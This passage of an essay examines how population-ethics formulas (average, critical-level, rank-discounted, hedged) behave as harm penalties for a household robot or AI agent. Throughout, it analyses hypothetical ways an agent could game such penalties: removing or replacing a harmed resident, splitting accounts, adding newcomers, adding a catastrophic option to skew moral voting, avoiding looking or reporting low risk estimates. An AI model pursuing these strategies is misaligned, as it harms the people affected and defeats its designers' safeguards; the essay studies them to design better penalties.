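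With q = 0.5, c = 0 and untransformed welfare, the weights for four people are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the penalty for the shortcut is 0.5 × 8 = 4. The limit on newcomers keeps the penalty at or above 3.375, however many arrive with a welfare of 10. The formula also makes it hard to compensate for A's loss by helping someone else. Giving B an extra 8 would cancel the whole penalty under the total view, but here it only reduces the penalty from 4 to 3.5.

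Removing A, by contrast, cuts the penalty from 4 to about 0.6. Although c is zero, the critical level for the three remaining residents is 8.75, because adding anyone worse off would shift them to smaller weights. Asheim and Zuber point out that, in general, the critical level can lie anywhere between c and the welfare of the best-off person.

Weights that shrink with rank can also leave people almost unprotected. Suppose 29 people in an apartment block have a welfare below 2, and A ranks next with 10. The penalty for lowering her welfare to 2 is then 8 × 0.5³⁰, less than a hundred-millionth. The weights would shrink more slowly with a q closer to 1.

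Tarsney and Thomas find an even stranger result, which they call the Snobbish Conclusion. With twenty people at 100 and q = 0.5, adding one person at 99.9 lowers W by about 0.05. Then adding any number of people at 200 would raise W by less than 0.0001. Tarsney and Thomas call this result crazy. It is hard to see why a designer would want a robot to turn away someone with an excellent life because her neighbours' lives are slightly better.

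### What a large background population does

Most people and animals are unaffected by anything a household robot does. They make no difference to a critical-level penalty, but they can reverse the incentives created by an average-welfare penalty. Tarsney and Thomas use the term "background population" for those who will exist at the same welfare levels whichever option someone chooses. They prove that, when this population is large enough, the average view ranks outcomes the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average welfare.

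The reason is a short calculation. If a group joins a background whose average welfare is c, the average changes by

(group's total welfare − c × group's size) ÷ (group's size + background's size)

The numerator is the critical-level formula. When the background population is large, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the numerator determines the ranking.

The background doesn't have to be very large. Suppose the house also has mice with a welfare of 0, and the software counts them. Without the mice, removing A erases the average penalty. Tarsney and Thomas's formula for the necessary size gives 12 here, so with thirteen mice the robot does slightly worse by removing her. But the mice also make newcomers more valuable. With thirteen mice, one newcomer with a welfare of 10 reduces the shortcut's penalty from 0.47 to 0.02, compared with a reduction from 2 to only 1.6 without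 them.

Suppose the software counts everyone in a large city where the average welfare is 10. The penalty then works like a critical level of 10, so adding people at 10 earns nothing and removing anyone below 10 counts as an improvement. If the software counts all living vertebrates, the average depends mostly on fish. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that there are at least 10¹³ wild vertebrates, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans. They think the average is probably close to zero, and may be slightly negative, because most small animals die young. The robot would then earn credit for adding almost any happy person and, if the average is negative, for adding some people whose lives are not worth living.

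Counting so many animals also shrinks the penalty for A's loss to less than a trillionth. The designer could restore the scale by multiplying the penalty by the population size. This would closely approximate a critical-level penalty, with the critical level determined by the fish's welfare.

Leaving out the dead doesn't avoid the problem, since the living animals are numerous enough to cause it, and it also creates a new one. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, two agents each want the highest average welfare from their own time onwards. The first can create one person at 0, who will soon be gone, or one at −1, who will live later. The second then adds either three people at 5 or one at 6. If the first creates the person at 0, the second ignores her and adds the one person at 6, so the first agent gets an average of 3. If the first creates the person at −1, the second adds three people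 at 5 to bring the average up, so the first agent gets 3.5. The first agent therefore creates the worse life, although the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 would have given both agents a higher average. A robot whose software drops the dead from an average could have the same reason to manipulate its own later choices.

Other people could manipulate it too. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in another galaxy who create vast numbers of beings with welfare near zero to make average utilitarians here act like total utilitarians. In the house, someone who wanted the robot to bring in more lodgers could breed mice.

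When the background population is large, variable-value views behave like averaging, and rank discounting approaches absolute priority for the worst off, with a critical level equal to the highest welfare in the background. With enough people in the background, rank discounting counts removing almost anyone below that level as an improvement.

### How the formulas respond to each move

The table gives the penalty after the shortcut alone and after the shortcut plus one further move. The newcomer has a welfare of 10. Splitting turns A's remaining 2 into two entries of 1, and merging combines A and B into one entry of 12. The critical-range row uses the highest penalty for levels from 0 to 10, and the last two rows use the same values of g and q as above. The robot gains from a move if the penalty is lower than in the "No further move" column.

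| Formula for W | No further move | Add a newcomer | Remove A | Split A | Merge A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 | −2 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 | −0.67 |
| Critical level of 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| Critical level of 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 18 | −2 |
| Critical range, highest penalty | 8 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Variable value | 6 | 4.8 | 4 | 10.8 | 2.27 |
| Rank-discounted | 4 | 3.69 | 0.63 | 6.44 | 0.38 |

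## Can any rule avoid all of these incentives?

All but one of the formulas in the last table reward the robot for changing who is on the list. The exception, the highest penalty over a range of critical levels, still lets the robot replace A with someone better off. A cleverer formula may not help, because Gustaf Arrhenius, who raised the sadistic conclusion, has proved several theorems showing that very plausible conditions on ranking populations contradict one another. These theorems matter to a designer only if a penalty has to meet those conditions.

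### A contradiction in three steps

Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of six of these theorems. One of them needs only four conditions:

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one where everyone is better off is better.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and also adding people with good lives doesn't make an outcome worse.
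- Inequality aversion: take some very well-off people, a worse-off group and any welfare level in between. If the worse-off group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to be at the level in between.
- Quality: some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living. (This rules out the repugnant conclusion.)

Suppose the population with excellent lives is the four residents at 10, and a life at 0.3 is barely worth living.

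| Outcome | Population | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 people at 10 | |
| 2 | 4 people at 11 and 432 at 0.1 | At least as good, by dominance addition |
| 3 | 436 people at 0.2 | At least as good, by inequality aversion |
| 4 | 436 people at 0.3 | Better, by egalitarian dominance |

Outcome 4 is therefore better than outcome 1, which contradicts quality. The number 432 is just large enough to keep total welfare from falling between outcomes 2 and 3. A rule that gives more weight to the well-off might need billions of newcomers instead, but the proof works as long as some number is enough.

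Total welfare violates the quality condition. Average welfare, positive critical levels and rank discounting all violate dominance addition. A robot using one of these three rules could therefore receive a penalty for improving the residents' lives while letting in people who would be glad to live there.

The only judgments about welfare that the proof requires are whether one life is better than another and whether a life is worth living. It doesn't require judging how much better one life is. Inequality aversion is most plausible if small steps connect any two welfare levels. In Thomas's example, each step is about as important as the welfare gained from eating a gram of chocolate. Someone who thinks that love or art belongs to a different class from small comforts can reject inequality aversion.

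The proof also doesn't need a complete ranking. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, requires "at least as good as" to be transitive but lets it leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Leaving a pair unranked doesn't avoid the theorem if one of its conditions requires that pair to be ranked.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Quality may be the easiest condition to drop. In the joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Broome, Ng and Asheim, agree that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be adequate, and that its other properties may be decisive. They don't endorse the conclusion, and they disagree about why avoiding it is unnecessary. Some distrust intuitions about huge numbers, or suspect that people picture a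 life barely worth living as a bad one. Others read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion, as Huemer (2008) does in *In Defence of Repugnance*, or doubt that anyone has defined "a life worth living" clearly enough.

Spears (2021), one of the signatories, posted a summary of the statement. Some readers objected that the statement relies on its signatories' reputations and adds no new arguments, and one asked how anyone could know that thirty equally prominent people didn't hold the opposite view. Other readers replied that the field had developed around avoiding the conclusion and had long neglected the arguments for accepting it. Spears answered that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint statements about method are common in other fields. The critics are right that 29 signatures reveal little about how opinion divides across the field, but the signatures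 show that researchers in the field no longer all accept the requirement.

In a discussion of Elliott Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021), Spears concluded that a satisfactory population ethics is possible without this requirement. Knutsson also thinks satisfactory answers already exist.

Arrhenius's 2011 theorem was an attempt to rule out this way of avoiding the problem. It replaces quality with a weaker condition, which excludes a worse result that he calls the very repugnant conclusion. Ranking populations by total welfare implies this conclusion too. A hundred people at −10 and 10,401 people at 0.1 have a combined welfare of 40.1, so they rank above four people at 10, whose total is 40. Thomas found a mistake in the proof, but repaired it for a slightly weaker version of the theorem.

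None of this makes total welfare a good penalty. Its main fault is that lodgers can make up for A's loss, which is still a fault even if the repugnant conclusion is true.

### Leaving outcomes unranked

Eckersley instead concludes from the theorems that AI systems making high-stakes decisions, such as allocating doctors' time, shouldn't have an objective that ranks every outcome. He thinks learning the objective from people doesn't help, because their choices between pairs of outcomes will reflect the same conflicting principles.

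One of his alternatives is a partial ranking, in which the system treats some outcomes as impossible to compare. He proves that the system must then leave at least two comparisons in the cycle undecided. For example, if it accepted all three steps in the table, transitivity would imply that outcome 4 is better than outcome 1.

His other alternative is to give each comparison a probability. Any single ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities that each condition is violated must add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has a 25% or greater chance of being violated. For a cycle with n conditions, that minimum is 1/n.

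Parfit suggested, in a related proposal about value itself, that some outcomes are only imprecisely comparable, like the genius of Einstein and Bach. The step from outcome 2 to outcome 3 might then fail because it destroys the best things in life. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, replies that the best things need not disappear, because a life barely worth living could consist of sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering. He also points out that one can reach outcome 3 through many small changes, in which one well-off person loses slightly and many worse-off people each gain at least as much. It is hard to believe that the outcomes before and after such a change stay incomparable however many people gain.

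An AI agent also has to do something when its ranking gives no answer. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, and treating the options as equally good, but admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing is more practical for a household robot than for a hospital system, where a delay can kill a patient.

Treating unranked options as acceptable creates a loophole. Suppose the robot may take any step that isn't worse at every critical level from 0 to 10. Lowering A's welfare from 10 to 2 is worse at every level, so the robot can't do that directly. It can, however, do the following:

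1. It moves A out and off the list. W falls by 10 at a critical level of 0 but doesn't fall at a level of 10, so the rule allows this.
2. It lets her back in with a welfare of 2. W falls by 8 at a level of 10 but rises by 2 at a level of 0, so the rule allows this too.

The result is the outcome the rule forbids. The software can prevent this by comparing each step with both the original baseline and the previous step.

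An agent that assigns probabilities to the candidate rankings could act only when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask for help. That is a sensible precaution where humans are available, but uncertainty about the rankings doesn't remove an incentive they all share. Every formula in the previous section gives a penalty of zero if someone with a welfare of 10 replaces A, so an agent that is unsure which formula is right still has a reason to replace her.

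Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain about their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents that are uncertain about their objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives.

### Does the theorem bind a penalty?

A penalty built from a formula W inherits W's ranking of populations and all its problems. A penalty on losses doesn't rank populations. Suppose A has 10 and B has 2, and the robot swaps their positions. The penalty is 8, because A loses 8. If the robot starts from the swapped position and swaps them back, the penalty is 8 again, because B loses 8. No ranking could produce both penalties, since it would have to place each outcome below the other.

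With outcome 1 as a fixed baseline, the total penalties for the four outcomes in the table are 0, 0, 39.2 and 38.8. The rule therefore violates inequality aversion, because no number of small gains for newcomers can make up for what the original four lose. The rule would be extreme as a theory of what makes the world better, and it does not rank harmless outcomes. But it suits a penalty, which is meant to stop the robot from harming people while it pursues some other goal.

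### Four conditions for a penalty

A designer escapes Arrhenius's theorem this way but still has to deal with dilution, removal and splitting. The argument below is not a published theorem. It follows from the definitions, and tests four conditions:

- Unaffected additions change nothing: adding someone with no loss leaves the penalty the same.
- Removal never helps: taking a harmed person out of the house, or off the list, never lowers the penalty.
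- Splitting changes nothing: spreading one person's loss over several accounts leaves the penalty the same.
- Concentration counts: among eight people, a loss of 8 to one of them brings a higher penalty than a loss of 1 to each.

Any useful penalty must also be higher when the robot harms A than when it harms nobody.

Suppose the software calculates the penalty from only the current list of losses. After the shortcut, the list is (8, 0, 0, 0), and removing A changes it to (0, 0, 0). If removing someone can never lower the penalty, the penalty for (0, 0, 0) must be at least as high as for (8, 0, 0, 0). But if adding unaffected people never changes the penalty, (0, 0, 0) has the same penalty as (0, 0, 0, 0), the list for a house in which nobody lost anything. The penalty for harming A is then no higher than the penalty for harming nobody. No formula can solve this using only the current list,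 because the list contains no trace of A once she is removed, so the software has to keep a record of her.

Preventing splitting also conflicts with giving extra weight to concentrated harm, because a split-proof rule can depend only on the total loss. The designer can reduce the incentive to split, but only by protecting less against concentrated harm. If the rule raises each loss to the power 1.2 instead of squaring it, one loss of 8 counts for 12.1 and eight losses of 1 count for 8 in total. Splitting A's loss of 8 equally among eight accounts therefore removes exactly the extra weight that the rule gave to concentrated harm.

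More information removes both conflicts. If the software tracks everyone in the baseline and counts A's death as the loss of all her prospects, killing her scores 10 and injuring her scores 8. Removing someone then never lowers the penalty, provided the zero point isn't above the welfare she has left. If the software also has a record of which accounts belong to the same person, it can add up each person's losses before squaring them.

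| What the software knows | Rule | Unaffected additions | Removal | Splitting | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current losses only | Average | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Current losses only | Sum | meets | fails | meets | fails |
| Current losses only | Sum of squares | meets | fails | fails | meets |
| Also what happened to everyone in the baseline | Sum | meets | meets | meets | fails |
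| Also what happened to everyone in the baseline | Sum of squares | meets | meets | fails | meets |
| Also who owns each account | Square each person's total, then add | meets | meets | meets | meets |

A rule can meet all four conditions, but only if the designer has information that may be hard or impossible to get. Without reliable identities, the plain sum is the safest choice, because failing to penalize concentrated harm more heavily is a smaller fault than using a penalty the robot can shrink by registering accounts.

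Even the rule in the last row leaves some bad incentives. If the software starts counting new lodgers' losses when they move in, the robot still has a reason to turn away anyone its noise would bother. The rule also can't protect E, the child whose existence depends on the renovation, since no baseline contains her before her parents conceive her. To cover people like E, the designer needs a way to compare different populations, so Arrhenius's theorem applies again.

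### Hedging between theories

Sometimes the designer doesn't have to choose a theory. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) suggests that all the theories may agree on a particular real decision. All the formulas in the last section's table penalize the shortcut, but they give different results once the robot adds or removes people.

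Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, examine what happens when someone weights each theory's verdict by her credence, or degree of belief, in it. They call the result expected moral value. Suppose a designer has a credence of 1% in total welfare and 99% in average welfare, and takes both scales at face value. Someone with a welfare of 4 could join n people at 10. The total view counts this as a gain of 4 and the average view as a loss of 6 ÷ (n + 1), so the expected change is

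0.01 × 4 − 0.99 × 6 ÷ (n + 1)

This is positive once n reaches 148, so in a large apartment block, a theory the designer almost certainly rejects determines the choice. Greaves and Ord show that the same happens with variable-value views and views that count only existing people. As the population grows, the stakes on those views shrink or stay bounded, while the stakes on the total view stay fixed or grow without limit.

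Strictly, the view that prevails is a critical-level view. For example, credences of 40% in total welfare and 10% in a critical level of 5 are together equivalent to a credence of 50% in a critical level of 1.

The effect can also be large outside the limit. In one of their examples, living people give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people per century, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it.

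Greaves and Ord discuss several replies. One is that theories have no common scale, so nothing rules out multiplying the average view's numbers by a million, which would reverse many results. Some philosophers conclude that comparing theories makes no sense. Others rescale the theories to give each equal influence, which makes it harder for one to dominate the rest. Another reply is that expected value goes wrong when a tiny probability is attached to enormous stakes, as when a mugger promises unlimited happiness in return for a wallet. Greaves and Ord take this reply seriously for the repugnant conclusion, which can return through a tiny credence in the total view. They think it is weaker in ordinary cases, because nobody should be nearly certain that the total view is false.

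A more basic weakness of hedging, for penalties, is that it mixes the incentives of the views it combines. With equal credence in total and average welfare, again taken at face value, the penalty for the shortcut is (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5. If a newcomer with a welfare of 10 then joins, the penalty becomes (−2 + 1.6) ÷ 2 = −0.2, which is a small reward for the robot. If the robot removes A instead, the penalty stays at 5, because the average view lowers it by as much as the total view raises it.

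### Letting theories vote

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) was an early attempt to train AI agents without a common scale for comparing moral theories. It tested two voting methods in small simulations of the trolley problem, where an agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people to one. In these simulations, utilitarianism counted all harm, while a rule-based theory counted only harm the agent caused.

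In Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and its credence determines how much those votes count. Theories learn to vote tactically. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track. The agent almost never chose a compromise between the theories' favourite actions when one was available.

Variance voting instead rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread, then adds them up, weighted by credence. It found the compromise and took account of the stakes. But adding an option that both theories rank last can change its result. Suppose five people are on the main track, and the agent has a credence of 60% in utilitarianism. If the method rescales the scores for this choice alone, the agent diverts the trolley. Now add a "doomsday" button, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and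 −10 under the rule-based theory. Most of utilitarianism's spread now comes from the button's score, so the rescaled difference between five victims and one shrinks from 2 to about 0.03. Under the rule-based theory, the difference between the same two actions shrinks only from 2 to about 0.22, so the agent lets the trolley hit the five.

Ecoffet and Lehman found the same kind of reversal in their simulations. An AI agent that could add to its own options would therefore have a new way to weaken a penalty. It could gain the ability to cause a catastrophe, never use it, and so leave the theory that counts most strongly against its plan with too little influence to block the plan.

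## What if the AI agent does not know how many people it affects?

The examples so far assume that the software knows who is in the house and what each person would lose, but a real system often has to guess. It may not know how many stakeholders exist, for instance how many people are asleep upstairs. It may know how many people are in a block of flats, but not how many of them the fumes from its action will reach. Or it may know that forty AI systems run on a server, but not whether any of them can suffer a loss that matters.

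An average penalty divides the sum of losses by the number of stakeholders. Uncertainty about how many stakeholders exist mainly affects the divisor, uncertainty about how many the action reaches affects the sum, and uncertainty about whether a being counts affects both. The probability-weighted rule in *Be Considerate* doesn't separate these cases, so a designer who wants to treat them differently has to decide what to average first.

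### The order of averaging

Suppose A loses 8, and the house is equally likely to contain 4 people or 16. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) compares three ways of averaging under risk, and each gives a different penalty in this case.

| Method | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average in each case, then take the expected value | ½ × 8 ÷ 4 + ½ × 8 ÷ 16 | 1.25 |
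| Divide the expected loss by the expected number of people | 8 ÷ 10 | 0.8 |
| Find each possible person's expected loss if she exists, then average over all possible people | 8 ÷ 16 | 0.5 |

A total penalty is 8 whichever step comes first, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values.

Each way of averaging can also favour the wrong plan. Gustafsson and Spears (2023) show this for the expected average with an example in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*. Ann exists in only one of two equally likely states, and Bob exists in both. Ann's welfare is 1 under either option. The first option gives Bob 1 if Ann exists and 7 if she doesn't, and the second gives him 9 if she exists and 1 if she doesn't. The second is better for Bob in expectation and makes no difference to Ann, but its expected average is 3, compared with 4 for the first.

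The same thing happens with losses. If Ann is at home half the time, the robot would rather take 8 from Bob when she is in, for an average loss of 4, than take 6 from him when she is out.

Dividing the expected loss by the expected number of people affected has a different fault, which is that it can give a lower penalty to a plan whose average loss is higher in every case. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* illustrates this with welfare levels, but its numbers can also be read as losses. In the example, two cases are equally likely. Plan A harms one person by 10 in the first case and nine people by 20 each in the second. Plan B harms nine people by 11 each in the first case and one person by 21 in the second. Plan B has the higher average loss in both cases, yet its penalty is 12 and Plan A's is 19. Gustafsson and Spears find the same kind of reversal when they average each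 person's expectations.

### Very large and very small numbers

Suppose that everyone the action reaches loses 1, and that the agent counts only those people. The action reaches 1 person with probability 0.9 and 100 people with probability 0.1. The expected total loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. The expected average loss is 1, because the average is 1 in either case. An agent penalized by the average therefore has no reason to prefer a safer action that can reach only one person.

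The expected total does give it a reason, but the unlikely case contributes 10 of the 10.9. With more extreme numbers, the unlikely case makes up nearly all of the total. A one-in-a-million chance of taking 1 from each of a billion people adds 1,000 to the penalty. Almost anything a robot does might carry such a chance, and anyone who can get the software to assign a high enough probability to a far-fetched threat can steer the robot. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

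In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) offer a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the objection to Pascal's Wager that many gods might exist. They argue that other remote possibilities can offset the one under consideration. This helps a robot choose between two jobs, since both might lead to a distant disaster, but it helps less when the alternative is to do nothing. A penalty on losses ignores gains, so a remote chance of saving a billion people can't cancel a remote chance of harming them, and under an inaction baseline doing nothing always scores zero.

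Averages have the opposite problem, because they give too much weight to the possibility that few beings count. Suppose four people share the house with 1,000 ants, and the designer thinks there is a 90% chance that ants count. The expected average penalty for a loss of 8 to A is

0.1 × 8 ÷ 4 + 0.9 × 8 ÷ 1,004 = 0.207

Nearly all of this comes from the 10% chance that ants don't count. The same loss to one ant adds only 0.007, about 1/29 as much, even though there is a 90% chance that the ant counts. Under an expected total, the first loss would add 8 and the ant's loss would add 7.2.

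*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* gives an extreme example of this. Ava, an average utilitarian, assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to solipsism, the view that only she exists. She believes that if solipsism is false, there are 10¹⁸ beings with welfare. Taking one unit of welfare for herself then has about a thousand times the expected value of giving a thousand others a thousand units each. Variable-value views can have the same problem, and rank discounting can have a more severe form of it.

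### Caps and cautious estimates

A designer who dislikes these results can limit how much any one outcome contributes to the expected value, or replace the expected value with a cautious upper estimate such as the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile is the lowest figure for which the loss has at least a 95% chance of being at or below it. The table compares three plans in which each person reached loses 1.

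| Rule | 1 person, or 100 with probability 0.1 | 1 person, or a billion with probability one in a million | 1,000 people for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 10.9 | about 1,001 | 1,000 |
| Expected total, each outcome capped at 50 | 5.9 | about 1 | 50 |
| 95th percentile of the total | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |

The cap removes the mugger's influence, but once a plan is sure to harm fifty people, harming more people doesn't increase the penalty. The cap also distorts choices between risks. Taking 1 from each of fifty people for certain gets a penalty of 50, while a 99% chance of taking 1 from each of a million people gets 49.5, so the robot picks the second.

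Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of risky value has some such drawback, because it must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure gain for a tiny chance of an enormous one. A timid theory permits passing up a potential gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank option A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

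A similar argument works for losses. It starts with a certain loss of 50, then repeatedly cuts the probability by 1% and makes the loss vastly larger. If the penalty rises every time, then after about 1,375 steps a one-in-a-million chance of an astronomical loss scores worse than the certain loss of 50. If there is a step where no increase in the loss would raise the penalty, the robot will accept any increase in the loss there for a 1% cut in its probability. Penalties are numbers, so their ranking must be transitive, and the designer has to choose between a robot that unlikely disasters can paralyse and one that neglects very large harms.

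The percentile rule neglects unlikely disasters in a way that is easy to exploit. A plan with a 4% chance of killing everyone in the city can have a penalty of zero. If the software assesses each action separately, the robot can take twenty independent risks of this size and still receive no penalty, even though the chance of at least one disaster is 56%.

An upper estimate of the headcount is also cautious only when the formula multiplies by it. If the house contains either 4 or 16 people and the software divides by 16, A's loss of 8 scores 0.5, the lowest possible score. To be cautious, an average penalty needs a high estimate of the losses and a low estimate of the headcount.

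### When it pays not to look

Suppose β is 1 and a robot can sand a floor, a job worth 3. There is a 25% chance that somebody is asleep in the next room, and the dust would do her 8 units of harm. The robot can look into the room first without lowering its score. If it finds someone there, it does best to skip the job and score 0.

| | Sands without looking | Looks, and sands only if the room is empty |
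|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 2 | 0 |
| Score if the penalty covers only people it has detected | 3 | 2.25 |
| Score if the penalty is the expected total | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2.25 |

If the penalty covers only detected people, looking leaves the robot 0.75 worse off on average. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the door shut, and would give up a little reward to have its camera switched off. If the penalty uses the expected total instead, looking leaves the robot 1.25 better off.

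The difference doesn't depend on these particular numbers. With an expected total, the average penalty for sanding is 2 before the robot looks and still 2 afterward, since a 25% chance of 8 and a 75% chance of 0 average to 2. The robot can always ignore what it sees and do as well as before, so looking never lowers its expected score if looking itself carries no penalty. The same is true of an expected average and of an expected total with a cap on each outcome.

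This isn't true of the other rules. Suppose the robot will take the shortcut either way, and the software divides the loss by the expected number of people. The penalty is 0.8 if the robot doesn't count them. If it does, the penalty becomes 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, so the robot does better not to count. The robot can also do better by not looking under the percentile rule. If the chance of a sleeper is 4%, sanding without looking scores 3, while looking first scores 0.96 × 3 = 2.88 on average.

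An expected total gives the right incentive only if the probability is unbiased. When a camera fails, the software has to keep the 25% estimate instead of treating the unseen room as empty. If the robot supplies the estimate, it has an incentive to report a lower one.

### Harsanyi's theorem with a changing population

The best-known theoretical argument for adding up expected welfare rests on a theorem about a fixed group of people, which the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* sets it out. Suppose moral evaluation depends only on how good each prospect is for individuals, and both moral and individual evaluations obey expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Then one prospect is better than another exactly when it has the higher sum of individual utility numbers. Whether this supports utilitarianism depends on whether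 those numbers measure well-being.

A changing population creates a gap in the argument. If Ann exists in only one of two states, she has no welfare in the other, and so no expected welfare. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, fill the gap with a critical level c, which must be zero or higher. They assume that adding someone at level c to a state where she doesn't exist leaves the prospect exactly as good as before. Their other assumptions cover prospects in which the same people exist in every state:

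- The value of a prospect to a person is her expected welfare, and society's ranking also obeys expected utility theory.
- If two prospects give everyone the same expected welfare, they are equally good, and nothing except these expectations affects a comparison.
- If everyone is equally well off within each prospect, the prospect with the higher level is better.
- It doesn't matter which person has which welfare.

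They prove that society must then rank prospects by the expected value of the critical-level sum. In their example, an asteroid will end life on Earth after 10 billion people have lived with an average welfare of 50. An expensive programme has a 50% chance of diverting it. If the programme succeeds, 20 billion people live with an average welfare of 40. If it fails, 10 billion live with an average of 35. Attempting the programme is better only if the critical level c is below 15.

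Blackorby and colleagues also try letting the critical level depend on the welfare of the people already there. Their other assumptions rule this out, so it can depend only on how many there are. This excludes the expected average, but only because its critical level is the current average, which can fall below zero. The theorem therefore gives no argument against averaging if the designer's welfare scale has no negative numbers.

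McCarthy and colleagues provide a stronger one. They start from a single ranking of prospects for one person, where a prospect can include a chance of not existing, and make four assumptions:

- If every person faces the same prospect under two options, the options are equally good.
- If everyone in a group faces one and the same prospect, society ranks such options as the individual ranking does.
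- Swapping people's places in one branch of a lottery makes no difference.
- Adding the same chance of non-existence to two prospects doesn't change which is better.

The expected average breaks the first of these. In a variant of Gustafsson and Spears's example, Bob has 1 if Ann exists and 7 if she doesn't under one option, and the two numbers are swapped under the other. Each person's prospect is the same under both options, but the expected averages are 4 and 2.5.

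These assumptions alone don't lead to a total, because they also allow the expected total divided by the expected number of people. McCarthy and colleagues get the expected total, with non-existence fixed at zero, by adding the assumption that the individual ranking obeys expected utility theory. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) reaches expected total utilitarianism from a different set of weak assumptions.

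None of these theorems supports adding up losses alone. If A has an equal chance of gaining 8 and losing 8, her expected welfare doesn't change, so the gamble is neutral for her under all of them. But her expected loss is 4, because a loss penalty ignores the gain. The theorems count in favour of adding up welfare under risk, so a designer who penalizes only losses needs a separate reason for leaving gains out.

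### Beings that may not count

When the agent is unsure whether a being has moral status, an expected total multiplies that being's loss by the probability that the being counts. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a case in which pressing a button may harm someone in a video. There is a 10% chance that the video shows a real person and a 90% chance that it shows a robotic dummy. The uncertainty is about whether there is anyone to harm, not about which ethical theory is right, since harming a person would clearly matter. According to the paper, it is reasonable to be at least 10% confident that some current AI systems have wellbeing.

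Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares this weighting with two simpler rules for beings that might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. The precautionary rule treats them all as sentient, and the other rule treats none of them as sentient. Sebo finds the second rule less plausible than either weighting or the precautionary rule. A probability threshold falls between the two simpler rules. According to *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), Sebo and Long argue that a probability of about 1 in 1,000 is enough for moral consideration when the possible harm is severe. If a penalty counted losses in full above that threshold and ignored them below it, an AI agent would have a reason to shift its harm onto systems just below the cutoff.

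McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects that nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to say which side of a threshold a system is on. Weighting losses by probability avoids the threshold but still requires an estimate. If experts' estimates for one system range from 1% to 50%, the penalty for a loss of 8 ranges from 0.08 to 4.

McClelland proposes asking an easier question, whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He points out that sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so they have no colour experiences whether or not they are conscious. Likewise, a designer could give zero weight to an AI system with no states that would feel good or bad. The designer would then have fewer doubtful cases, but would still need to estimate the probability that each remaining system is conscious.

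*Artificial Persons* (2026) rejects the focus on sentience. It argues that an AI system without feelings could still be a person in the philosopher John Rawls's political sense, if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Weighting by the probability of sentience would give such a system almost no protection, however strong its claims. A designer could instead weight by the probability that a being counts for any reason, but would then need a way to measure losses to beings that feel nothing.

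Individuals who each count for very little, or who probably don't count at all, can together outweigh people if there are enough of them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, estimate that there are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences, and moral concern is proportional to that capacity, insects together outweigh humanity by more than a thousand to one. One author is tempted to accept that humans deserve much less priority than they get, while the other would rather change the principles that lead to this conclusion. A household robot could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If 1,000 copies of a simple AI system each have a 1% chance of counting and would each lose 8, their total expected loss is 80, ten times A's loss.

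Copies of one system probably either all count or all don't, which affects the rules that replace expected values. If each copy's chance of counting were independent of the others, about ten copies would count, and the 95th percentile of their total loss would be 120. If the copies all count or all don't, there is a 99% chance that the total loss is zero, so the 95th percentile is also zero.

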